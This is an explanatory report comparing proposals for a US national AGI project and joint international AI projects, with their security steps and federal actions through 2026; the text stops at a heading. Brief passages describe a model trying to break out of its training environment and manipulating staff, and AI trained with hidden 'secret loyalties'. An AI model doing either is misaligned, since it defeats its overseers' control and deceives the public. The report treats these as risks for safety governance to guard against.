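# National AGI projects and joint international AI projects: the proposals, and the near-term security steps that suit each

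## What a national AGI project and a joint international project would be

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people do. Private companies are trying to build it today. In a national AGI project, one government would direct AGI development, whether it owned the laboratory or hired companies to run it. In most proposals, that government is the United States. In a joint international project, several governments would sponsor and oversee development together.

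A national AGI project is nicknamed a "Manhattan Project for AI", after the secret American programme that built the atomic bomb during the Second World War. A joint international project is nicknamed a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Chatham House, a London policy institute, says CERN dates from 1954 and pools expertise and resources on a scale beyond any single country's means. The actual proposals don't divide as neatly as the nicknames suggest into secret national projects and open, shared ones.

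### The vocabulary

Definitions of AGI differ. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines it as a system that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. The research organisation Forethought sets a higher bar in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), requiring the system to do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. An AI that matched the best experts in every field but cost twice as much to hire would be AGI under the first definition but not the second. The position paper *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) tabulates other people's definitions but doesn't offer its own, because the term is so contested. The choice of definition could have legal consequences, since Forethought's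 note includes a draft treaty whose interim terms would expire five years after AGI arrives or in 2045, whichever comes first, with an expert committee to settle the date if necessary.

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, such as the one behind a laboratory's newest flagship chatbot. Since "most capable" is hard to write into a law, planners often use the amount of computation that goes into training instead. The draft treaty sets the threshold at 10^27 floating point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and lets the new organisation change it as methods improve.

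Training produces a model's *weights*, a long list of learned numbers. A thief who copied the weights could run the model on their own chips without having paid for the training. *Algorithmic insights* are the methods and know-how for training a model, held in code, documents and people's heads. One example is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that the transformer's inventors used roughly as much data and computing power as other researchers already had. The advance therefore lay in the idea. A company can lock weights inside a data centre, but engineers take insights with them when they change jobs.

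*Vetting* means checking a person's background and conduct before and during access to sensitive work, as when a company asks whether an applicant has undeclared ties to a foreign competitor. A *security clearance* is a government's formal permission to see classified information. An engineer at an aircraft maker, for example, may need one to see the drawings of a military radar. *Classification* is secrecy that a government imposes by law, with penalties for disclosure. If a government classified a training method, a researcher who explained it at a conference could go to prison, whereas her employer, acting alone, could only dismiss or sue her. A company can vet its staff without a national project, but clearance and classification involve a state, normally one particular state, so they matter a great deal for who else could later join.

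### Two nicknames, many plans

In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to and acquire AGI. Rendall and colleagues treat this as one sign that a narrative of a race with China has taken hold. A government could race in that sense by paying several companies at once. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) concerns a different plan, merging all Western AGI development into one project, and gives a Manhattan Project for AI as an example. Forethought notes that a government can be heavily involved through defence contracts or public-private partnerships while several projects continue.

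A large federal AI programme does not have to aim at AGI. President Trump established the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025, and the Department of Energy leads it. The mission director's letter in the department's *Summaries of Participant Breakout Sessions* (2026) describes the mission as a coordinated national effort to speed up scientific discovery with AI.

"CERN for AI" is an even looser term. Sastry and colleagues distinguish four possible meanings: a shared pool of computing power for any large AI project, an international body that trains frontier models, a body that applies AI to public goods such as clean energy, and a body that works on AI safety. The Future of Life Institute (2024), an organisation that campaigns on AI risk, presents a version that would centralise frontier training in one facility supervised by an international inspectorate. Science|Business,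 a news outlet on research policy, describes a quite different project, a research facility for European scientists. The dispute there is over whether to build a new central site, as the computer scientist Holger Hoos wants, or to extend the supercomputers Europe already has. In *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, Reddel and Pataki criticise earlier proposals for considering only the use of AI in science and academia.

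According to a comment under *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the Simon Institute found 14 prominent proposals and 3 existing projects that use the label "CERN for AI". Its meanings range from a safety institute that tests models to a plan for European computing capacity. The commenter says a language model helped write the comment, so the exact figures may be wrong, but the other sources describe a similar range of meanings.

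Some people would reserve the name "CERN for AI" for projects that resemble CERN itself. *The European Commission is playing with words*, an opinion article in Science|Business, lists features that a European confederation of AI laboratories considers essential to CERN's success, including a founding treaty and purely public money. The best-known American version, from the policy researcher Miles Brundage, does not meet that standard, because he wants companies as well as countries to pool their resources in a single civilian effort. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage acknowledges that his definition leaves much open, including the goal, the member countries and the legal form, and he thinks "Manhattan Project for AI" is no more precise.

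### Five questions that separate the plans

Five questions about each plan are more useful than its nickname: who pays for and owns the project, who may join, whether members ban frontier development outside it, who holds the model weights, and what the project publishes.

One country can control most of a joint project's decisions if it owns enough of the project. Forethought's plan, Intelsat for AGI, is modeled on the international consortium that built the first global satellite network. Votes would be allocated by equity, and the United States would hold 52% of them, enough to make most decisions alone. Only major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights, would need wider agreement.

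Choosing members means trading speed against legitimacy. Forethought expects a small group to reach agreement faster, but concedes that it would represent few of the world's people. A United Nations project would be more legitimate and more likely to include China, but Forethought judges it less feasible. The scientific precedents are somewhat encouraging. Sastry and colleagues observe that CERN, the International Space Station and the fusion experiment ITER all involved cooperation among geopolitical rivals.

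The ban on frontier training outside the project probably matters most. A project whose members impose one (an *exclusive* project) has time to slow down when a model looks dangerous, because no member's companies are about to overtake it, but its monopoly also concentrates power. Without a ban, the project is one more competitor and may lose its lead by being cautious. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) is the purest exclusive plan, with one institution for the whole world. A coalition that included neither the United States nor China would have no authority over the leading laboratories in either country, so plans for such coalitions, such as a European CERN for AI or the blueprint for "bridge powers", have to work without a ban that binds the United States and China.

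If a joint project keeps its model weights in one country, that country can seize the project once it succeeds. Forethought therefore proposes encrypting the weights and splitting them among the founding members, if that proves technically possible.

Publication is a separate matter from custody, though discussions often confuse the two. Brundage argues that a project has to keep its weights secret, because securing a list of numbers means keeping it secret, but that it can publish its rules, safety work and defences. He thinks too much secrecy would even weaken the defences, since fewer outside experts could criticise the design.

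| Plan | Who pays and owns | Who may join | Ban on outside development | Who holds the weights | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private companies (today) | Companies and their investors | Any firm with enough money and chips | None | Each company | Whatever each company chooses |
| US government project | The US government, with its own laboratory or contractors | US participants | Only if the plan merges all projects into one | The government or its contractors | Little |
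| MAGIC | Member states together | States that sign | Yes, on all other advanced AI | The consortium | Benefits go to signatories |
| Intelsat for AGI (Forethought) | Members, by equity; US 52% | Nine founding states; other states and firms can buy in | Yes, above a computing threshold, unless the project approves | Founding members, in encrypted parts | Weights only after a supermajority vote |
| CERN for AI (Brundage) | A coalition of countries and companies | A small group that grows | None set out; the project relies on a large lead | The project, under the strictest security | Its rules and safety work; perhaps weaker models |
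| CERN for AI (CFG) | European governments, with business partners | EU states and like-minded others | None | The European institute | Benefits go to participating governments and businesses |

The last row refers to a European plan from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank. CFG's *Building CERN for AI* presents the plan as a way to build AI that people can trust and to revive Europe's technology sector.

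### Private companies as the baseline

The first row shows the current arrangement, which both camps want to change. A handful of companies train frontier models with their investors' money, under light oversight. The Trump administration has promised to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers", and Rendall and colleagues quote the president in September 2026 insisting that America leads and will keep leading. Sastry and colleagues noted in 2024 that frontier laboratories were increasingly withholding information about how they train their flagship models, including how much computing power they use.

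People who favour a national project mostly worry that China will get there first or steal the weights, and that a company cannot defend itself against a hostile state. Supporters of a joint project usually start with legitimacy. Brundage argues that because everyone bears the risk of a technology this powerful, neither a firm that answers to shareholders nor a government that pursues its national interest should develop the technology's most dangerous forms alone. Both camps can also argue that several companies at similar levels of capability cannot easily stop to fix a safety problem, because a rival will pass them. Brundage thinks a single project with a long lead would have time to stop.

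Neither kind of project would necessarily improve on what exists. In a 2024 analysis, Forethought guessed, with much uncertainty, that merging Western development would do net harm, because one project so close to the US government would concentrate power and because China might respond by speeding up. In a 2026 note, it tentatively preferred a joint project to the feasible alternatives, but was least confident about the comparison with well-regulated private companies. The 2024 analysis also argued that good and bad versions of each arrangement differ more than one project differs from several. That seems right, and it is a reason to ask the five questions about every plan before asking which kind of project it is.

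### Planning backwards from two end states

*Backcasting* is planning that starts from a desired end state and works back to the steps that lead to it. Someone who has to be at a wedding in another city at noon on Saturday works out which train she needs to catch, and then when she needs to buy the ticket. Forecasting instead projects present trends forward. Backcasting suits this subject because nobody knows which kind of project governments will choose, if they choose either, and the decision could come quickly. Forethought wants someone to work out the best version of a joint project now, in case an event changes political sentiment and leaders act in a hurry.

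In a national AGI project, one government would direct the training of AGI at a guarded site. Before that could happen, someone would have to build data centres that a hostile state cannot break into, and the government would have to security-clear the workforce. In a joint international project, several governments would oversee the training together. Each would want assurance that outsiders cannot steal the weights and that its partners cannot misuse them, so this project would also have to start with secure data centres. But it would need foreign engineers and inspectors inside them, so a citizens-only rule that suits a national project would obstruct a joint one.

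A *compatible step* is a near-term measure that is useful under both a national and a joint project. A *committing step* makes one of the two outcomes much harder or more expensive to reach. For a couple who cannot decide whether to move abroad, repairing the roof is a compatible step, since they will either live under it or sell the house for more. Selling the house is a committing step. Commitment comes in degrees, since the couple could still change their minds after the sale and buy another house, perhaps at a worse price.

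Brundage offers a candidate for a compatible step when he urges governments and companies to prepare for the highest level of weight security on the scale devised by RAND, an American research institute, even if no CERN for AI ever follows. Forethought's 2024 analysis likewise puts research on better information security among the measures that are "robustly good" with one AGI project or several. (Its comparison is between one Western project and many, which is close to the choice between national and joint without being the same.)

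How a government carries out a security step can change whether it suits a national project or a joint one. Brundage would like a crash effort on security that publicly aims to prepare the way for a joint project. He fears that other companies and countries would see a secretive effort as an attempt to race ahead, whether or not it was one. The security measures might be identical in both cases, but secrecy would give potential partners less reason to trust the people in charge.

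Waiting can also commit governments to a course, because the longer they wait, the harder it becomes to fund a project that is decisively ahead. Forethought wants its joint project to pay for training runs several times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, and it expects the largest run to cost a trillion dollars by the end of the decade.

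## A US government AGI project: proposals, objections and federal steps so far

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a US government AGI project in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. One of them, *IV. The Project*, predicts that the US government will be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. Aschenbrenner calls his main claim descriptive, meaning that the government will step in whether or not anyone wants it to. But most of the essay argues that the government should step in, and someone who doubts the forecast could still accept that argument.

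### Aschenbrenner's argument

The argument has five premises:

1. AGI is a few years away, and superintelligence (AI much smarter than people) will follow soon after.
2. Superintelligence will be militarily decisive, and a lead of a few months could be enough.
3. Private laboratories cannot keep their weights or their algorithmic insights from China's intelligence services.
4. Only the state can protect them.
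5. Only the state, with its laws and elected leaders, should command anything so powerful.

He concludes that AGI has to become a government project, preferably a couple of years before the crisis rather than during it.

In 2024, he thought AGI in 2027 was a real possibility, expected superintelligence by 2030, and thought the whole US arsenal would probably be obsolete by the early 2030s. In his summary of the series, on a Stanford Digital Economy Lab event page (2024), he claims that superintelligence will give a "decisive economic and military advantage". According to his biography on the same page, he had founded an investment firm focused on AGI, so he stands to gain if investors believe AGI is close. That is a reason to look for other evidence on the dates, but it doesn't count against the rest of the argument.

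Aschenbrenner devotes a separate essay, *Lock Down the Labs*, to the claim about theft. In his worst case, China steals a model that can do AI research by itself, just before American laboratories put it to work. China could then run the same research on its own chips, and the American lead would vanish. But he thinks protecting the methods for building AGI is more urgent, because laboratories are inventing them now, years before the AGI models' weights exist. He estimates that stealing these methods would help China as much as having a computing cluster at least ten times larger. By his account, thousands of people in the laboratories had access to the most important methods in 2024, with almost no background checks.

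Outsiders can't easily verify how bad the leaks are. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), based on a year of work on how to set up and secure a national project, claims that every American frontier laboratory is "almost certainly CCP-penetrated" (Chinese Communist Party). The investor Marc Andreessen, whom Aschenbrenner quotes, says he assumes China downloads American AI research every night. The firmest public case in *Lock Down the Labs* is the arrest of a Chinese national accused of taking AI code from Google.

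Even if the laboratories leak, the claim that only the state can stop the leaks needs separate support. Aschenbrenner concedes that some private firms keep secrets very well. Employees of quantitative trading firms could give away their employer's whole advantage in an hour's conversation, yet the firms stay ahead. He thinks AI laboratories could probably defend themselves against ordinary industrial spying too, but would need the state once China makes AGI its top intelligence priority. He cites an unnamed security expert, who estimated that China would probably still get the weights if a private company made a crash effort to protect them, and that only something close to a government project could reduce the chance to below 10%. The premise depends heavily on that estimate, and Aschenbrenner does not explain how the expert reached it.

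Governments also lose secrets, and Aschenbrenner's own list of successful espionage includes 22 million security clearance files taken from the US government. He admits the record is imperfect but bases his case on what only a government can do, such as threatening leakers with prison, vetting staff intensively and drawing on the National Security Agency's knowledge of how states attack.

He considers government command of AGI the better of two bad options. He finds it reckless to let a chief executive control what would be the world's most powerful weapon, and he notes that the special governance structures of AI laboratories collapsed at their first test. He would rather trust the courts, elections and generals who refuse illegal orders, because they have restrained American governments for much longer. But he remarks in a footnote that a chief executive could stage a coup without the cooperation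 of the laboratory's employees, because AI would have replaced most of them by then. By the same reasoning, a president whose AI systems had replaced most officers could carry out an illegal order even if generals refused.

He imagines the government working with AI companies much as the Pentagon works with Boeing, without having to nationalise them. Laboratories and cloud companies might "voluntarily" merge their efforts in a joint venture under government direction. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars, and the Senate might confirm the key officials. Companies could keep their shareholders and develop civilian products once the initial danger had passed. The government would keep the work secret and guard the data centres holding the model weights.

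His plan is also less national than the nickname "Manhattan Project" suggests. He wants Britain, Japan, South Korea and NATO allies to contribute talent and parts of the chip supply chain, and he would offer other countries a share of the peaceful benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects. But he also wants all the big computing clusters in the United States, so allies would be contributing to a system that the US government could keep for itself. Forethought's plan to split encrypted weights among the founding members is meant to prevent this.

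### What the Commission asked Congress to do

Five months after the essays came out, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) recommended that Congress establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" that would be "dedicated to racing to and acquiring an Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) capability". The report lists this first among its key recommendations, and all 12 commissioners voted to approve the report.

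The Commission's one-sentence definition of AGI contains two different standards. One is systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", which a machine could meet by matching people. The other is systems that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which sounds more like what Aschenbrenner calls superintelligence. A program with this definition could announce success at very different times, depending on which standard its managers applied.

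As part of its proposal, the Commission wants Congress to give the executive branch "broad multiyear contracting authority", with funding, for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. An agency that can sign multiyear contracts can more easily promise a company enough income to justify building a huge data centre than one that relies on annual budgets. The Commission also wants the secretary of defense to give AI-related items a "DX Rating", the top priority in a system that lets the government have its orders filled first. A supplier of electrical transformers, for example, has to fill a DX-rated order before its other customers' orders.

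Neither request would take a laboratory away from its owners. The recommendation does not cover merging companies, guarding weights, vetting staff or classifying research, although security is Aschenbrenner's main reason for wanting the state involved. A government could carry out the whole recommendation and end up with several well-funded companies that are as easy to steal from as before. On the day the recommendation was published, a freelance journalist objected in the Obsolete Newsletter that the Commission was calling for a militarised race on "threadbare evidence".

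### How much computing power the money would buy

A national project might also train a larger model than any company could. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, July 2025) estimated how much larger, but did not recommend such a project. It was written for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Berg and Ho assumed that the government would start the project, which would pool the private sector's chips and spend the same share of national income as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo moon programme did at its peak. That share was 0.4% of GDP for the Manhattan Project (about $122 billion a year in today's economy) and 0.8% for Apollo (about $244 billion).

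Their first calculation takes the Apollo budget for three years and asks how many floating point operations it buys:

- 80% of the money goes on hardware, and each dollar buys 30% more computing power every year. Three years of spending then buy as much as 0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.69) × $244 billion, or about $780 billion, would buy at the first year's prices.
- A dollar spent on Nvidia's H100, a standard chip for training AI, buys 2.2 × 10^10 operations per second. Using less precise arithmetic doubles that.
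- The training run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, and the chips do useful work 40% of the time.

Multiplying these gives about 1.2 × 10^29 operations. The second calculation projects Nvidia's sales to American customers and assumes that one project gets most of the chips. The project would then have the equivalent of 27 million H100s, enough for a training run of about 3 × 10^29 operations. Berg and Ho's headline estimate is between the two, at 2 × 10^29 operations by the end of 2027. That is roughly 10,000 times the computation used to train GPT-4 and 500 times the largest training run known when they wrote. They thought this would put the project about two years ahead of the existing trend.

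A training run that size in one place would need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than the 5.7 gigawatts that New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho think the government could secure that much power. Companies had already planned 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity for 2027, and the government could use emergency powers to direct such plants to the project.

The estimate covers only physical limits. Berg and Ho assumed the money and political support would be available, and they list several things that could prevent the projected result. For example, if a war over Taiwan triggered the project, the war would also cut off many of the chips. Engineers also usually run a series of smaller experiments before a very large training run, and these take time whatever the budget. The figure is therefore better read as an upper limit on what a determined government could have done from 2025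 than as a forecast.

Private spending in 2026 weakens the case for public money. Tom's Hardware (2026) put the planned capital spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta for that year at about $725 billion, roughly three times Berg and Ho's annual budget for an Apollo-scale project. Some of that pays for things other than AI training, and the four companies compete with one another. But American industry clearly doesn't need public money to spend on an Apollo scale. It can't easily put all its chips into one training run, however. Berg and Ho calculate that pooling chips alone, with no extra energy, would multiply the largest project's computing power by four or five and bring progress forward by about a year.

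### One project or several

A year's gain from pooling is one argument for merging the laboratories. In their 2024 analysis for Forethought, Hadshar and Davidson examine what else would change if all Western AGI development became one project, and find that several of the expected benefits might cancel out.

A single US project would reduce racing between Western companies by merging them. The benefit could be smaller than it seems, because teams inside one project also compete and regulation could ease a race between separate companies. Competition also gives laboratories reasons to look for faults in rivals' systems and to publish safety research that makes them look more responsible than their rivals. A merger would remove both incentives.

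The effect on the race with China is harder to work out. Pooling chips would speed up American development, and a larger lead would let the United States slow down later, when the most dangerous systems arrive. Aschenbrenner similarly talks about using some of the lead for safety. But a merged project would probably be more bureaucratic and less inventive, and China might centralise in response. A government that had merged an entire industry to beat China would also find it awkward to announce a pause, even if its lead were large enough to allow one.

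Forethought's analysis addresses theft, which is central to Aschenbrenner's case. A single AGI project would have fewer security systems that could fail, more money for protection and better access to government expertise. But it would also be the obvious target for foreign intelligence services, and might face serious attacks before its defences were ready. If it grew large enough, it might even have more people and buildings to protect than the separate companies would have had.

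Hadshar and Davidson do not know how these effects balance, but they conclude that merging is more likely to stop dangerous models from spreading widely than to stop theft by China, which worries Aschenbrenner most. Better protection would shut out weaker thieves, such as terrorist groups and poorer states, while China has the means and would have a stronger motive to keep trying. Hadshar and Davidson also doubt that good security requires a merger. The government could protect several companies, or set a high standard and let the companies pay for it, which they might do willingly given how much money is at stake.

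The deciding factor for Hadshar and Davidson is that a single project would concentrate power. With several projects, a company that misbehaves has competitors with the skill and motive to expose it, and customers can buy from someone else. A single project would face neither constraint and would work more closely with the government than any one of several companies could. They worry in particular about *secret loyalties*, where someone trains an AI system to serve one person's interests while it appears to serve everyone's. With a single project, fewer independent experts would be able to notice this. In the worst case, a small group could use the project to take permanent control of the country.

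Careful design could reduce the danger. For instance, the project could be limited to initial training and safety testing, then required to share slightly weaker models with private companies that adapt and sell them. Hadshar and Davidson think such arrangements would be less robust than real competition, because a government can reverse a policy more easily than it can recreate lost rivals. They lean against centralising because they had not seen a plan that would stop a very powerful project from ignoring its own checks.

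They say they would change their minds if governments proved unable to secure several companies or to regulate the race between them. Their position also depends on how likely they think a catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend) is. They put the probability below 10%, which they say is lower than many people's estimate. Someone who puts it at 50% might accept a good deal of concentrated power in exchange for a better chance of slowing down.

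They also dispute Aschenbrenner's forecast. Rising costs are likely to reduce the number of projects, but not necessarily to one, because a market that earns more than twice the cost of building AGI can support two builders. Antitrust law also makes a single project less likely.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about speed. Aschenbrenner accepts that regulation might work if AI develops slowly. But he expects a single year in which the situation changes every week and officials have to decide, on ambiguous evidence, whether to delay a training run by three months while China catches up. Hadshar and Davidson's alternative, several well-regulated companies, needs regulators who can keep pace, and they probably couldn't if progress were that fast. Someone would still have to make the decisions, but it would remain unclear whether merging the companies would improve them.

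### How a single project might restrain itself

Some of the harm Forethought fears depends on how the government organises the project. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, takes no position on whether to centralise and asks how to reduce the damage if it happens. Her abstract promises four priorities, though the executive summary lists three: keep assessing how hard it is to align powerful AI, keep the option of abandoning the race, and plan from the beginning for the world after AGI. She then proposes seven features:

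- reporting rules and protected channels that carry warnings quickly to the leadership
- procedures for pausing a training run
- a board of technical experts with binding authority, which Congress would grant by law
- internal auditors, and a separate team that estimates the probability of catastrophe
- a geopolitics division that tracks rivals and prepares for crises such as the theft of weights
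- a project to develop ways of verifying international limits on AI
- limits on how far AI systems may take over the research

The pause procedure is the most fully worked out. A junior engineer who sees a model trying to break out of its training environment could ask a designated colleague to stop the run at once. While on duty, that colleague would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The engineer would then have to justify the pause to the compliance and risk teams, perhaps within an hour. A pause longer than an hour or so would need more senior approval, and the board would make the final decision. Hastings-Woodhouse borrows the principle from Toyota, where any worker on a production line can pull a cord to stop it. She recognises that a saboteur could abuse this power, but thinks the need for senior approval keeps that risk small.

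The project would also stop before training began, after the main stage of training, before anyone used the model inside the project, and before the model received any new permissions. At each stop, the technical staff would present a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe enough, and the board could let them continue only by a supermajority. Nuclear engineers already work this way, and designers of American reactors have to show that a large core meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years. Nobody yet knows how to make a complete safety case for models much more advanced than today's, so Hastings-Woodhouse concludes that a project that followed the rule would probably have to pause.

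This is hard to reconcile with the Commission's recommendation, under which Congress would fund the program in order to race. A board that kept refusing permission would defeat that purpose, even though it would be doing its job under the other plan.

The proposals do use a single project's freedom to stop without a domestic rival overtaking it as a protection against accidents. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that in 2025, Anthropic's safety policy let the company lower its safeguards if a less careful competitor was getting ahead.

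The proposals offer less protection against the abuse of power. The geopolitics division would prepare for "internal power grabs" as one of several contingencies, and the board's independence would depend on a law that the same government enforces. Whistleblower protection might help, but Hastings-Woodhouse thinks existing law may not cover the people who would need it, because a worried engineer can rarely prove a "substantial and specific danger" from a model nobody has released. Hadshar and Davidson ask what would stop the project from ignoring its checks, and that question is still open.

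### What the federal government has done

Between November 2025 and November 2026, the Trump administration took four steps that people might mistake for the start of a national AGI project. The test for each is whether the state came to own a laboratory, direct its work, possess its model weights or impose legal secrecy on its methods.

The Genesis Mission, the Department of Energy's programme of AI for science, gives the federal government a research programme to direct but does not change who owns the companies that train frontier models. Of the federal steps so far, its background most suggests an AGI project, because the department repeatedly compared AI to the Manhattan Project in 2025, as Berg and Ho observed. But using a model to search for battery materials is not training AGI, even if a federal department pays for the computer.

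In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, the leaders of those companies promised to set up internal controls and teams to monitor what their models can do, to work with outside auditors, and to form an independent committee to oversee the monitoring teams. President Trump called the accord morally binding, and an Associated Press report in Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), describes it as voluntary self-policing by the industry. According to a December report from the Czech news site iDNES.cz, *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), the companies promised to have the teams and auditors in place by the end of 2026 and want the committee to meet by 31 January 2027. The accord gives the president no new power to order a repair if the auditors find a serious weakness.

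On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that coordinates federal policy on AI ("super intelligence" is his preferred name for AI). It reports to the president and his chief of staff. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads it, and the Pentagon's chief technology officer is one of his deputies. This seems to fit Aschenbrenner's expectation that the national security state would get involved. Clayton has also said that "the risk of not being first is high", which is close to Aschenbrenner's view of the race.

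Its powers are much more modest. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the Force will leave industry with the main role in managing AI risks. It will review how the government learns about hacks and other incidents, and recommend improvements under the government's existing powers. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* adds that the Force will not operate as a research laboratory. Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026) reports that in mid-October the Force told laboratories to report incidents and warned, "A failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

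Three of the four outlets say the Force has 120 days to report; the Associated Press report carried by Fortune doesn't mention a deadline. The report would be due on 1 February 2027 if the period began with Trump's announcement, or about two weeks later if it began in mid-October. According to the Journal, the Force's charter allows an extension, so the date is not firm. The charter also allows the Force's functions to pass to a government agency. A permanent agency with the right to demand incident reports would be a bigger change than the Force's report itself, although it would still supervise private companies rather than command them.

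The Justice Department's task force comes nearest to the question of secrecy. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), a law firm's summary, dates the founding memorandum to 13 October and the public announcement to 5 November. The memorandum speaks of safeguarding American leadership "against compromise" and of misuse by foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters. The task force has six functions:

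- organising the department's criminal and civil cases that involve AI
- keeping investigations by different offices from colliding
- recommending which offences to pursue first
- acting as the department's contact with the Super Intelligence Force
- absorbing an earlier AI task force and coordinating the lawsuits that the department itself brings
- writing guidance on prosecution and advising on legislation that promotes innovation "without burdensome regulation"

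Prosecutors were already pursuing people who stole AI secrets, as the Google case shows. Better coordination may deter some thieves, but it doesn't make any information classified. An engineer who explains her employer's training method at a party faces the same law as before, and convicting her wouldn't make the method secret again.

| Proposal or step | Ownership of laboratories | Command over their work | Frontier weights | Legal secrecy | What else the state gains |
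|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's project | Can stay private | Yes | Under state guard | Yes | A single merged effort |
| The Commission's program | No | Through contracts | Not covered | Not covered | First call on supplies |
| Genesis Mission | No | No | No | No | A federal science programme |
| White House Accord | No | No | No | No | Promises of controls and audits |
| Super Intelligence Force | No | No | No | No | Incident reports and policy advice |
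| Justice Department task force | No | No | No | No new classification | Coordinated prosecutions |

The accord provides only fairly light supervision, but that does not yet refute Aschenbrenner. He expected the mood in Washington to turn sombre only around 2026 or 2027, and thought proof of Chinese infiltration might finally move politicians. He also expected companies to join the project more or less voluntarily, citing their earlier voluntary commitments to the White House as a precedent. The accord could be a step towards such a project or the administration's substitute for it. So far the evidence favours the second reading, since iDNES.cz reports that Trump rejects the gravest warnings about AI and insists that nobody can put the brakes on its development, which gives him little reason to take over the companies.

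### How a government could compel the laboratories

If a later crisis changed his mind, or a successor's, the government might not need a new law. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, the Defense Production Act lets the president compel companies to accept contracts that are "necessary and appropriate to promote the national defense", and control how essential materials and services reach the market. The Act is used regularly. Berg and Ho count more than 100 uses during the COVID pandemic, and note that the Manhattan Project relied on a similar power to put its own needs first.

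The government could use the Act to create an exclusive AI project without nationalising any company. It would place an enormous order for chips and data-centre capacity on behalf of one project and require chipmakers to fill that order before any others. The other laboratories would keep their staff, shareholders and legal right to train models, but they would lack the hardware to train their next models while the order lasted. Hastings-Woodhouse calls this a possible "de-facto ban" on frontier training outside the project.

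Read literally, the Act seems to allow it, but whether a president could do it in practice is disputed, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts. The Super Intelligence Force's instruction to work within existing powers is therefore a weaker limit than it appears, because those powers include the Act. Weights would be harder to obtain than chips, because the Act was written for goods that a factory can deliver to one customer instead of another, and a company that hands over a copy of its weights still has the original.

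## Joint projects that include the United States: MAGIC and Intelsat for AGI

Aschenbrenner would let allies contribute to an American project without giving them control of it, but two other plans would give them some control. In October 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed MAGIC, one laboratory with a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI. In January 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill published a proposal for Intelsat for AGI, a consortium in which the United States would hold most of the votes. MAGIC would do more than Intelsat for AGI to end the race if every major power joined. Intelsat for AGI would require much less of the United States, because MacAskill chose its terms with American consent in mind.

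### MAGIC: one laboratory for the whole world

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis object to waiting until after training to test models, because a model might become dangerous while it is still learning. They want overseers who watch the training and can abort it, which they think requires a single site and a ban on training advanced models anywhere else.

Member states would enforce the ban through cloud companies, which would have to refuse any training run above 10^24 floating point operations. These companies already track the size of their customers' jobs, so the authors expect governments would need no new domestic monitoring. Later, members would also keep a register of AI chips and stop exporting chips to countries that stayed out or broke the rules. Narrow systems, such as software that reads medical scans or detects fraud, would remain legal.

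The limit is low. Berg and Ho's figures imply that GPT-4, which was already on sale, took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, so MAGIC would have outlawed training a model with a twentieth of that computation. The consortium would also have to keep lowering the limit, because better methods achieve the same capability with less computation.

MAGIC's researchers would start with models about as capable as GPT-4 and try to redesign them so that it is possible to prove what the models cannot do. They would build something more capable only if that worked, and would otherwise stop and wait for a breakthrough. The proposal concedes that there is little evidence that such designs are possible. It also warns that a technique that gets the same performance from a smaller model could, if it leaked, make the largest existing models far more powerful. MAGIC would therefore vet its findings before sharing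 them, even with scientists from member states.

The building would have no internet connection. Staff would work in separate compartments, undergo background checks and monitoring of their private lives, and face prison for disclosing secrets. A joint laboratory has no criminal courts, so the host country or the scientist's home country would have to prosecute. The proposal cites the Manhattan Project, which employed 130,000 people at its peak, as evidence that large projects can keep secrets. But spies inside that project gave the bomb's design to the Soviet Union. The case shows that a government can hide a project from the public, which is easier than hiding its methods from a rival.

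The authors acknowledge that this level of security conflicts with openness to all countries. They propose that many states join the ban while only a few carefully chosen scientists do the most advanced research. Everyone else would receive the benefits, beginning with scientific discoveries such as new medicines. Countries with no scientist in that group would have to trust the countries that had one.

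*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) describes four separate bodies that governments could set up: a commission to build expert consensus, an organisation to set standards and monitor compliance, a partnership to develop advanced AI and spread access to it, and a project for safety research. MAGIC would combine development with safety research and add a worldwide ban, which is by far the hardest part to obtain.

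### What MAGIC would need from China

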